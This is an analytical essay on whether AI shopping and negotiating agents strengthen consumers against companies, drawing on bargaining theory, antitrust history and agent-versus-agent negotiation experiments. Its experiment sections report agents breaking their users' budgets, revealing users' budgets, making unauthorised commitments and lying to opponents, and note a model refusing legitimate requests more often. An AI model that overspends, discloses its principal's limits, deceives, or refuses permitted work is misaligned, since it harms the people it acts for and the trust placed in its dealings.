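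On the other hand, spam filters got much better for ordinary users as control moved from volunteer blocklists to large email providers such as Gmail. But Google's Chrome browser automatically blocks only the advert formats that an industry coalition, which Google co-founded, considers unacceptable. Gamba and colleagues report that uBlock Origin, an independent blocker, stops a far wider range on the Firefox browser. This is probably because Google sells adverts and had little to gain from spam. If so, the ownership argument is strongest where the owner profits from what the user wants to avoid. An Amazon agent might be very good at getting a refund from an airline but much less likely to recommend another shop.

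### What would count against the argument

Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how agent use varies by income and region, how free agents compare with premium ones on standard tasks, and what happens when agents of different ability face each other. The pessimists would be wrong about quality if free and premium agents got similar prices and refunds, and kept getting them after companies upgraded their own agents. Tests against a fixed opponent can't settle this because they don't measure how an agent would do against a better one.

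The spending argument would fail if companies that spent far more on agents did no better against the same customers. The ownership argument would fail if most people used agents from firms with no stake in the sale and could easily switch between them. It would also fail if agents provided by platforms sent users to cheaper rivals as often as independent agents did.

It is harder to test whether the weaker side is losing ground, because researchers would need to know how the same customers fared without agents. If premium agents beat free ones, the stronger side still leads, but its lead may be smaller than it was before people used agents. Sharp and colleagues cite workplace studies in which AI tools helped less experienced staff most, though they doubt this will carry over to agents that manage whole workflows. If consumers followed a similar pattern, people who never used to dispute a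 bill would gain more from a free agent than people with lawyers gain from a premium one, and the gap could narrow.

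## The case that balance needs organisation and law

Optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about how good each person's agent will be. Others think even an excellent agent can't do much for someone facing a large company alone. They argue that people gain power over companies by acting together, usually with help from the law.

### Galbraith's opposing power

Galbraith made this argument in *American Capitalism* (1952), and *The Essential Galbraith* (2001) reprints its main chapter. Economists had long expected rivals to keep a firm in check, because a mill that overcharges loses customers to another mill. But by the 1950s a few big firms dominated many American industries and rarely competed on price. Galbraith looked instead for a check on the other side of the market, among a firm's customers, suppliers and workers. He thought they would organise against a powerful firm both to protect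 themselves and to take a share of its monopoly profits.

In the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked 72 hours a week, and 24 hours straight every fortnight when the shifts changed. A customer who disliked one mill's prices could buy elsewhere, but a worker usually couldn't move or go without pay. Galbraith believed that the steel companies' power brought the steelworkers' union into being, and that the union ended the abuse. The timing doesn't quite fit, because the companies gave up the twelve-hour day in 1923 under pressure from President Harding, and the largest of them didn't recognise the union until 1937.

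Galbraith's other main example was the chain store. A big retailer can keep a manufacturer unsure whether the next order will come, and the fear of losing it is often enough to get a lower price. Galbraith thought the chains did this on shoppers' behalf, and that this was why Americans never built large consumer cooperatives like those in Scandinavia.

Galbraith didn't think opposing power always appears. Small housebuilders never became strong enough to bargain with their suppliers. Opposing power also stops working when demand is high, because a seller with a queue of customers can easily replace one who leaves. The Marxist critic T. N. Vance (1954), in *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power*, quotes Galbraith as saying that his analysis "also legitimatizes government support to countervailing power". Galbraith had in mind laws like those that helped American farmers, whose own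 attempts to organise had only partly worked.

The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith hadn't explained why two powerful sides would eliminate monopoly profits rather than divide them. Suppose a manufacturer makes a product for 60 and shoppers pay 100 for it. If a chain store forces the wholesale price down to 80 but still charges shoppers 100, the manufacturer and the chain each make 20 and shoppers gain nothing.

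Some evidence supports this. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, cites studies in which hospitals charged less where health insurers were more concentrated, and others in which patients' premiums rose anyway. She concludes that a strong buyer helps consumers only if it has to compete for their business. But she notes an exception when consumers themselves are the strong buyer, since they have no customers to overcharge. Stigler's objection is therefore weaker against shoppers who pool their buying through AI agents. It still applies to small firms that do the same, or to an agent provider that keeps the discount. Shoppers could also still hurt other people, such as delivery drivers, if a supplier forced to lower its prices cuts their pay.

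### Why large groups rarely organise

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why opposing power may never appear. Suppose an action is worth V to a whole group and costs C, and one member would receive a share F of the benefit. That member will pay for the action alone only if

F × V > C

If three airlines could save $20 million between them by suing an airport, each has nearly $7 million at stake, and any one of them would pay for a $1 million lawsuit. The million customers in the earlier example, who each paid a hidden $20 fee, also have $20 million at stake between them, but none of them would pay for the lawsuit alone. Each would also benefit if somebody else sued, so asking for contributions doesn't help much.

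Olson thought large groups usually organise only if they can either force members to pay or offer them something outsiders can't have. American unions negotiated contracts that made membership a condition of the job, and farm organisations sold their members cheap insurance.

This helps to explain why, as Galbraith noticed, farm cooperatives that bought fertiliser together did much better than those that held back crops to raise the price. A farmer who stayed out of a selling cooperative could sell everything at the higher price, but a buying cooperative could keep its discount for members.

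### Companies that play for the rules

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, describes another advantage of size. It distinguishes "repeat players", such as insurers, from "one-shotters", who might go to court once in their lives. Repeat players know the system better, and they can also accept losing some cases in order to get better rules.

If 100 customers challenge the same $20 fee and ten have strong cases, the company can refund those ten, pay them another $500 each to settle, and fight the other ninety. The rulings will then mostly favour the company, and its lawyers can cite them against the next million customers. If the company loses a case, it can reword its contracts or lobby for a change in the law.

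The ten customers who settled did very well, and a perfectly loyal agent would have told them to take the money, so better help in each case doesn't solve the problem. Galanter thought specialist lawyers could give one-shotters much of the expertise they lacked, but a lawyer can't turn down a client's best offer just to get a ruling that would help strangers. He saw more promise in organising one-shotters into groups, such as tenants' unions, that could plan across many cases.

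An agent provider would see all 100 complaints and could tell which ones would make good test cases. But unless its users had agreed in advance to hold out, it would have to advise each of them to settle.

### The help that New Deal law left out

Governments have sometimes helped people to organise or find representatives. In *Consumer Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Rory Van Loo traces the present weakness of American consumers to the 1930s, when Congress passed major laws for investors, workers and consumers. Investors and workers got help from third parties, but consumers didn't.

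Stockbrokers founded the New York Stock Exchange in 1792 by agreeing to deal only with one another. A 1934 law opened the exchanges to other investors' brokers, and a 1940 law required investment advisers to put their clients' interests first. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave workers the right to choose a representative to bargain for them and created an agency to enforce that right. The share of private-sector workers in unions rose from 14% to 34% in ten years, though the wartime boom probably helped.

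Consumers got a 1938 law that lets the FTC act against unfair and deceptive practices. It deals only with the buyer and the seller, not with anyone who might help the buyer. Van Loo thinks this was partly because consumers had few helpers at the time. Estate agents worked for sellers, and consumer cooperatives never had more than 1.5% of retail sales. Strikes and the 1929 crash had also given politicians urgent reasons to deal with unions and stockbrokers, while consumer groups caused little trouble.

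The omission may matter less than Van Loo suggests. By his own figures, US mortgage brokers' share of the market grew from almost nothing in 1980 to over 65% by 2000, and about 90% of home buyers had their own agent by 2023. Neither the brokers nor the buyers' agents needed a New Deal law. But lenders and home sellers were generally willing to deal with them, and often paid them. A shopping agent that costs a retailer money can't expect the same cooperation, and Van Loo describes companies using lawsuits and technical barriers against such tools.

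### What agents could do for a group

AI agents could make several parts of organising much easier. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could find people with the same grievance and coordinate complaints or a joint exit. An agent that notices an odd charge on one user's phone bill could check whether other users have it too, then ask everyone affected whether they want to complain together.

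Agents could also make conditional promises. A user might tell an agent, "Switch my broadband if 10,000 of my neighbours will switch too and the price is below $40." Nobody then has to switch first and risk being stuck with the new company if too few people join. This doesn't remove Olson's problem, because some people will still wait for others to win a benefit that everyone gets. Conditional promises should work best for discounts that a group can limit to its members.

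Pooled buying is the simplest case. In the earlier bargaining example, a weak bargainer with no alternative pays 88 for a good that is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60. Now suppose a distant wholesaler sells the same good for 65, plus 10,000 for a delivery of any size. That is useless to a single household. But if N households share the delivery, each pays 65 + 10,000/N, and each one's outside option becomes

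d_b = 35 − 10,000/N

or zero if that is negative. The local seller now has to bargain with people who have somewhere else to go.

| Buyers in the group | Wholesaler's price per buyer | Outside option, d_b | Local seller's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,065 | 0 | 88 |
| 200 | 115 | 0 | 88 |
| 500 | 85 | 15 | 77.5 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 25 | 70.5 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 34 | 64.2 |

The buyers' bargaining weight is 0.3 throughout, so the whole saving comes from the alternative the group creates. (If the seller only has to match an offer that beats 88, the last three groups pay 85, 75 and 66.) The group doesn't have to use the wholesaler, as long as the local seller believes it would.

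A group can also weaken the seller's outside option. Snyder (2008) points out in *Countervailing Power* that a supplier can easily replace one small order but may struggle to replace a very large one. This fits Galbraith's warning about high demand. If the local seller has other customers waiting who would each bring it a gain of 30, the two sides' outside options add up to 55 for the group of 1,000, more than the surplus of 40. The group will then have to go to the wholesaler, and the seller won't mind losing its business.

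Pooling may achieve little if there is no wholesaler. Snyder cites studies of medicines and hospital services in which large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed.

The seller may also try to break up the group. Suppose it privately offers 715 of the 1,000 members a price of 70, slightly below the 70.5 they would pay as a group, so each is better off accepting. The remaining 285 are too few to make the wholesaler's delivery worthwhile, so the seller can charge them 88. It takes in 75,130, compared with 70,500 from the whole group.

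An agent that cares only about its own user would take the 70. To prevent this, members have to promise in advance to refuse private offers, or to pass them on to everyone. Software can record such promises and check that members keep them, but someone still has to write the rules and decide what happens to members who break them. Cheap agents therefore don't remove the need for an organisation, though they could make one much easier to start.

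### When joint bargaining breaks the law

A promise to refuse private offers could also break competition law, which restricts agreements between buyers as well as between sellers. An essay for the American Antitrust Institute (2004) argues that the law should treat buyers who gain power through collusion the same as sellers who do.

According to Alexander, US courts have generally accepted joint buying when it reduces costs such as ordering and delivery, but not when its purpose is to increase bargaining power. Sharing the wholesaler's lorry reduces delivery costs, but using the threat of the lorry to get 70.5 from the local seller looks more like an attempt to increase bargaining power. Small groups have less to fear in practice, because in 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat a stationers' buying cooperative as automatically illegal when nobody had shown that it had market power. Unfortunately,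 this means a group is legally safest while it is too small to worry a large seller.

The risk also depends on who is in the group. European competition law applies to businesses, so it doesn't cover households buying for themselves, although it might cover the company running their agents. In 1983, lawyers paid by Washington, DC, to defend poor people stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. They were small sellers facing one large buyer, much like Galbraith's steelworkers, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that their boycott was illegal price-fixing.

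Users of a shared agent might not know that they were coordinating. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software landlords used to set rents. The department treated RealPage as part of the coordination, and a proposed settlement would bar it from feeding competitors' current private data into its models. A company whose agents told thousands of tenants how much rent to offer could face a similar complaint from landlords.

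Workers and farmers can bargain together because Congress made exceptions for them. As Van Loo recounts, employers bankrupted an early shoemakers' union by having it prosecuted as a criminal conspiracy, and American courts didn't begin to abandon that approach until 1842. The Sherman Act of 1890 then banned combinations "in restraint of trade", and the Supreme Court applied it to a hatmakers' union in 1908. Congress responded in the Clayton Act of 1914, which declared that human labour "is not a commodity", but judges read the Act's protection for unions narrowly, and unions didn't get stronger protection until the 1930s.

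Farmers got their antitrust exemption from the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets them process and sell their produce together. The government can still step in if a cooperative raises prices too far. Alexander stresses that Congress cared more about raising workers' living standards and keeping families on their farms than about competition, which it didn't expect the exemptions to increase. Most other groups that have asked for similar treatment have failed to get it.

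In *Constructing Countervailing Power*, the legal scholars Andrias and Sachs (2021) argue that the law should go further and help lower-income people build organisations strong enough to counter the political power of the wealthy. They include tenants, debtors and people on welfare in their OnLabor summary, *Law and Organizing for Countervailing Power*. Such laws don't have to create the organisations directly. The Forge, a publication for organisers, gives the example of the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which required banks to serve their local communities and so gave residents something to organise around.

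People without power need to organise to get a law that helps them organise. Unions got one because they were already disrupting the economy, and Congress passed the 1935 act partly to reduce strikes. If agents made it easy for a million customers to leave a bank on the same afternoon, lawmakers might take more interest in those customers too.

### When leaving is enough

The main objection to this case is that most people don't need an organisation if they can easily go elsewhere. In the pooled-buying example, 1,000 households had to cooperate to create an alternative priced at 75. If an agent finds another local shop that charges 75, one household has the same alternative without needing neighbours, promises or lawyers. Pattison and colleagues also expect agents to make switching cheaper, which would make the threat to leave more believable.

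Customers who leave a seller independently can also protect those who stay. Suppose a seller charges 80 for something that costs it 60, and considers raising the price to 88. Its profit on each remaining customer would rise from 20 to 28, but it would lose 20 on each one who left. If more than about 29% leave, the increase loses money. So if a third of customers have agents that would automatically switch to a cheaper rival, the seller keeps the price at 80 for the other two-thirds as well, without any agreement among customers that could break competition law.

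This works only if the seller has to charge everyone the same price. If the seller can tell who has an agent, it can keep charging those customers 80 and raise the price to 88 for everyone else.

Leaving also requires somewhere better to go, and a customer may find that every bank has the same terms. Nor does leaving solve Galanter's problem, because when a customer leaves an insurer over an unfair fee, the court rulings in that insurer's favour still stand, and the next insurer can cite them too.

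## How much a better agent wins in negotiation

Sceptics expect people with weak agents to lose out to people and companies with strong ones. Researchers have started to test this by having AI agents haggle with each other. The stronger agent usually wins more, but the gap varies widely. Few of the experiments include the kind of seller most people deal with, which sets a price and won't negotiate.

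### A week of trading at Anthropic

The most realistic test so far is *Project Deal* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Nobody could intervene or approve deals once trading began.

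Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one version, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't know which until they had filled in a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods.

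For the same item, an Opus agent on average got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap is more than a fifth of the median price across the four markets, which was $12. The gaps are 12–13% of the mean price of $20.05, which is probably the fairer comparison for an average effect. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it.

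People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Since each person took part in only about five deals in the real market, the extra deals may have mattered more than the prices.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but it couldn't randomise which deals took place. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of the price gap came from searching rather than haggling. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different goods. The like-for-like gap is less than half as big.

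Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the gap shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less either. This may not hold elsewhere, because Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), which Anthropic cites, found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents perform.

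People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they gave Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. In a group of 28, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so some may have noticed a little. But they were comparing the results of all four markets side by side, whereas a real customer sees only their own deal and can't easily leave a bad agent without knowing it is bad.

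### Buyers lose less than sellers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with simulated deals in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They collected 100 real products, from electronics to houses, and had a language model estimate each one's cost to the seller. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the buyer's agent knew its user's budget and only the seller's agent knew the cost. Nine models negotiated against one another over 50 of the products, each as both buyer and seller.

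One experiment on unequal matches used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Weak buyers got only 3.0–5.1% off, so they paid 1–2% more. Weak sellers did much worse, giving DeepSeek-R1 discounts of 11–17% and taking in 7–14% less money.

Sellers lose a larger share of their profit than the figures from Zhu and colleagues suggest. The paper describes the figures as lost profit, but they measure the price received. If a product costs 75 to supply and sells for 94, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from 19 to about 6. However, the figures come from only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and the average price was $1.4 million, so houses must dominate them.

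The seller's agent mattered more in other pairings too. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

Newer models have overtaken all nine. GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, and few people choosing an agent today would face as wide a gap as the one between it and DeepSeek-R1. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a partly similar pattern with later models. In its simulation, a supplier and a retailer agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the retailer knows how strong demand is. The table gives the retailer's average share of the gain when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its weaker GPT-5-mini played each role.

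| | GPT-5.2 selling | GPT-5-mini selling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buying | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buying | 35.2% | 41.9% |

A buyer facing the stronger seller gained only 2.7 points by upgrading. A seller facing the stronger buyer gained 14.4 points, partly because GPT-5.2 held out longer when selling. In the earlier bargaining example, a 2.7-point gain would lower the price by about 1, while finding a rival offer would lower it by 17.5.

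This doesn't always hold. Upgrading the buyer's agent was worth 10.4 points when the seller had the weaker model, and in Project Deal the better model helped buyers and sellers about equally. But a shopper with a cheap agent, facing a company's best one, may not gain much by paying for a better agent. Small suppliers have more reason to worry, because they are the sellers in their deals with large firms. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart has used agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers.

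### Agents that break the budget

Weak agents also agreed to deals that their users had ruled out. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example from experiments by Zhu and colleagues. A buyer had $500 to spend on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the buyer's agent bargained the seller down to $900 and bought it.

The smallest Qwen model in the main experiment went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 0.5–3% for most of the other models. This happened when the budget was below the retail price, and sometimes below the seller's cost, so the agent often should have walked away. People with little money are the most likely to have budgets that low.

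Large budgets caused a different problem. When users could afford more than the retail price, some agents told the seller so, and the seller then charged more than retail. Other agents accepted the first offer within budget. Average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the two ends of the budget range. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that he would "not at all" trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

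Better models have largely stopped accepting loss-making deals. In Liang and Xu's simulation, the three companies' flagship models never accepted a loss-making contract when they bargained with copies of themselves. Their older, cheaper models did so 19.2% of the time, and nearly all of those cases came from two models that don't reason before they answer. One of these, GPT-4o-mini, made a loss-making deal in 36.2% of its negotiations, even though it had broken its budget less often than any other model in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Working out the expected profit on an uncertain number of sales is harder than checking a price against a fixed budget. A simple program that checks the sums before the agent signs would catch most of these errors, so users needn't pay for a flagship model just to avoid them.

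Agents that win good prices can still serve their users badly, for example by revealing private information or making commitments without permission. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that the usual measures of negotiation, which are how often agents reach a deal and how much they gain, don't cover these failures.

### A larger gain, shared less evenly

A stronger agent on the other side may also find a better deal for both sides. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, using more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. The agents divided up items, bargained over a treaty, or decided which public projects to fund and who should pay. The researchers ranked the models using LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

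More capable models increased the total gain but also took more from weaker ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the change from fair to exploitative play occurs within the range of today's leading models, so exploitation is already a concern.

Suppose two equally good agents find a deal worth 40 and split it evenly, so each user gets 20. Now one side upgrades, and its new agent finds a deal worth 50. If it takes 55% of that, the other user gets 22.5, which is more than before, but if it takes 65%, they get only 17.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that both sides gain.

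The type of game matters, although it is hard to say exactly how. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was the most robust to gaps in capability. But an earlier version of the work, the Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), found some of the strongest signs of exploitation in a similar diplomatic game. It measured exploitation as what a stronger agent took beyond a fair share, calculated for that game using the Nash bargaining solution. In preliminary tests with more than two agents, the stronger ones sometimes gained a bigger advantage by forming coalitions.

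Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help it bargain. Liang and Xu likewise found that more reasoning by GPT-5.2 sped up negotiations but had no statistically significant effect on the split. This counts against the idea, drawn from the board game Hex, that a patient user could make up for a weaker model by giving it more time to think. A Hex program can search ahead because it knows the rules and sees the whole board, but a negotiating agent doesn't know what the other side will accept and can't find out by thinking longer.

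### What a ranking of models misses

In Liang and Xu's simulation, patience affected the split much more than capability did. Each agent's prompt stated what share of its gain each side would lose with each round of delay. When the seller lost 60% a round and the buyer 10%, the buyer got 70.9% of the gain. With the rates reversed, the buyer got 40.2%. Bargaining theory predicts about 91% and 13%, so in both cases the side that lost more from delay got considerably more than the theory predicts.

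The simulation's main settings together explained only about 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and the model's capability for 8%. The calculation leaves out which company made the model.

Still, a user can change the prompt for free. When delay really cost sellers 30% a round, seven of the nine models did best when told it cost 10%. For buyers, the best figure varied by model, and pretending to be more patient sometimes reduced their gain. The other side had no reason to doubt the figure, because the prompt stated it as fact. A real landlord would have to guess how urgently a tenant needed to move, and could tell their own agent to act patient too. Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when both sides do this.

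The company behind the model mattered too. Liang and Xu matched the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba against each other, with these results:

| Model | Share of the gain when buying | Share when selling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | not given | 27.3% |

Qwen3-Max tended to respond to offers by adding a small margin to its costs, while Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the gain. Liang and Xu conclude that the provider predicts who wins better than capability does. But they tested only one flagship per company, and flagships aren't necessarily equally capable, so it is hard to separate the two. The finding is more useful as a warning that scores on general tests may not predict how well an agent haggles.

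Training for the task can matter more than general ability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and had it practise buying 802 products listed on Amazon. After each negotiation, it received a score equal to

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

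If the budget was higher than the seller's cost, paying the whole budget scored 0 and getting the product at cost scored 1. Walking away scored 0, and offering more than the budget scored −1.

At first the model opened close to its budget, then it learned to make very low offers. These became so low that sellers kept walking away, and its scores stopped improving. It then raised its offers a little, and later became aggressive again with better arguments. With a $56 budget for a $70 beauty product, the untrained model opened at $50 and eventually offered the full $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

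On 128 new products, the trained model captured 84% of the possible gain when it made a deal. GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, captured 44%, and the untrained Qwen model 24%. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained model scored an average of 0.41 as the buyer, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 in the same role. However, the trained model made a deal only 75% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. That would be a poor tradeoff for someone who urgently needs the product.

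This result is encouraging for people with cheap agents, because a small specialised model costs much less to run than a leading general one. But a company can train its sales agent the same way, using its real conversations with thousands of customers. On the customers' side, only an agent provider with many users could match that data. Liu and colleagues kept the seller fixed during training, so they didn't test what happens when both sides train.

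### Knowing what the other side wants

Companies also know more about their customers than customers know about them, but Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that AI agents often can't exploit this kind of knowledge. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some runs, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

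When only the seller had the list, its average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for a perfect deal. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. In its written reasoning, the seller usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but it then gave the buyer those things without asking for much in return. Deals were no more efficient when both agents had to write down what they would give and what they wanted for it.

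Cosentino and colleagues ran the main tests on one model, Qwen3-235B, and repeated them on DeepSeek-R1, so stronger or specially trained agents may do better. Even so, the result makes it look less dangerous for a shopper's agent to reveal what its user cares about. If the seller's agent learns that the user cares about the warranty, it may just offer a better one.

Revealing a budget is riskier, as it was for the buyers who paid more than the retail price. A budget gives the seller a number to aim for, and agents seem easily influenced by numbers. In the car negotiations, the final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. A simple instruction to open low and keep the budget private might therefore help more than a detailed profile of the other side. Companies also don't need a skilled negotiator to profit from personal data, since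 they can just quote each customer a price, as ZipRecruiter's pricing model did.

### People who haggle for themselves

All these comparisons are between people with better and worse agents. Someone with no agent might be worse off than either. The best evidence on this comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which students at the end of an MBA negotiation course bargained against an agent based on GPT-5.

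In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, the students, who were selling, got 39.7% of the gain and the agent got 60.3%. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, where the two sides could trade salary against other terms, the students got 53.8%, which was not statistically different from half. The students had just received extra coaching on this type of negotiation.

So trained people lost about ten points of the gain on price alone, compared with an even split. That loss is within the range that using a weaker agent caused in Liang and Xu's simulation. Most people have never taken a negotiation course and would probably do worse than the students. They would also have to spend their own time negotiating.

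Using any agent isn't necessarily better than using none. Pairs of students negotiating another job offer achieved 87% of the possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, but two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved only 75%, significantly less than the students. Adding software that tracked the negotiation and planned each round raised Gemini's figure to 86%. With this software, no model did significantly worse than the students, though the best models gained little from it. For users of cheap agents, adding such software may be more practical than paying for a better model.

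In the matches between models in *PieArena*, an agent that lied when its opponent didn't got about 3 points more of the gain. Grok 4 still negotiated well with a lie rate of 11%, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Lying for 3 more points might not be worth it for someone who has to deal with the same landlord or employer again.

People without agents can also benefit when others use them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game, players could let an AI agent take their turn. Groups gained significantly more in total when they had this option, and players who didn't use the agent gained 21.6% more when others did. The agents proposed better trades, which everybody could accept.

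Chip trading is a friendly setting, because players can gain a lot by finding the right swap and can't pressure each other in conversation. It resembles a second-hand market like Project Deal more than an argument over a bill. Players were also reluctant to hand over control. Only 19% preferred the agent that acted for them, while 44% preferred one that gave advice. But groups didn't gain significantly from advice, because players often changed or ignored it.

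In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gained only about as much as humans, but did so by making more generous offers. A company could learn to exploit that generosity.

None of these experiments compares how the same customers do against a real company when they have no agent, a free one and a premium one. Project Deal also had no comparison group of people who negotiated for themselves. Many participants would presumably never have got round to selling their old belongings without an agent, so even those with Haiku may have gained from having one. After the experiment, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

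### When the price isn't up for negotiation

The experiments are most relevant to houses, used cars, salaries and business contracts, where haggling is common. In a supermarket or on a travel site, the seller sets the price and the customer either accepts it or doesn't buy.

In one test, Liu and colleagues told the seller's agent to be stubborn and refuse nearly all offers. GPT-5.4's average score as a buyer fell to about zero, and even the specially trained model scored only 0.12. A company with a posted price can be even more stubborn, because it doesn't have to reply. Companies that do let agents negotiate can limit what those agents may agree to. If a company's agent can offer at most 5% off, even the best consumer agent can't get a larger discount from it. Liang and Xu report that commercial systems such as Pactum's give agents permitted ranges and fallback rules.

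The threat of losing the sale is usually what persuades such a seller, but the experiments show little about how well agents use it. Liang and Xu gave neither side an alternative, so both got nothing if they failed to agree. In *PieArena*, most models almost never accepted a deal worse than their alternative, which is a good start. But for a customer with a rival offer of 75, refusing to pay more than that is only part of getting the seller to go below its usual price.

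Older models were bad at using such offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) simulated the sale of a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. People in an earlier experiment had typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. The simulations varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much of a hurry it was in. When the agents also had details of the house and its neighbours, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in every case, even when the seller had a strong alternative and the buyer didn't.

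Some consumer agents in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) made a similar mistake and kept going back to experts who knew more than they did, even when they would have done better on average by staying away.

Stronger models may be better at this. A developer could also solve much of the problem without a skilled negotiator, by having software compare the seller's price with the best rival offer and buy whichever is cheaper.

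## How unequal access to capable agents is

Researchers decided which side got the stronger model in the negotiation experiments, but in real dealings each side uses what it can get and afford. In late 2026, companies and their customers can mostly use the same models. They differ more in the data, software and skill that turn a model into a useful agent.

### Models the public can't use

AI companies have models they haven't released. Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that these companies may have reached today's public scores earlier with private models. But most insurers and landlords have to buy their AI from the same price list as everyone else. The advantage is more worrying at a company like Google or Amazon, which develops models and also runs a marketplace, because it could use an unreleased model on its own customers.

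Companies also restrict access to some of the models they do release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply for Mythos and show that they need it for security or biomedical work. A bank's security team might qualify, but Mythos probably wouldn't negotiate any better than Fable.

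### Free and paid plans

In August 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text chats (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*, 2026). A free user can therefore ask what a contract means or get help with a complaint, but a chat alone doesn't send the complaint or follow up if no reply comes.

Paying users get newer models first. When OpenAI brought GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT in November, it left out the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, and gave no date for adding them, according to Schock's *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026). Go costs €9.99 a month and Plus, the next plan up, costs €23, according to La Prensa Libre's *Planes de ChatGPT* (2026).

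People without GPT-6.2 may be at little disadvantage for some purposes. Schock reports that it made far fewer errors than its predecessor on the kinds of question where users had reported mistakes, but its error rate was about the same on difficult legal and financial questions, which matter more in a dispute. It also refused legitimate requests slightly more often.

Developers pay by the token, a short piece of text. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. If an agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000 to claim a refund, the claim costs 60 cents. A long dispute in which it reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 could cost $20, which would cancel out a $20 refund.

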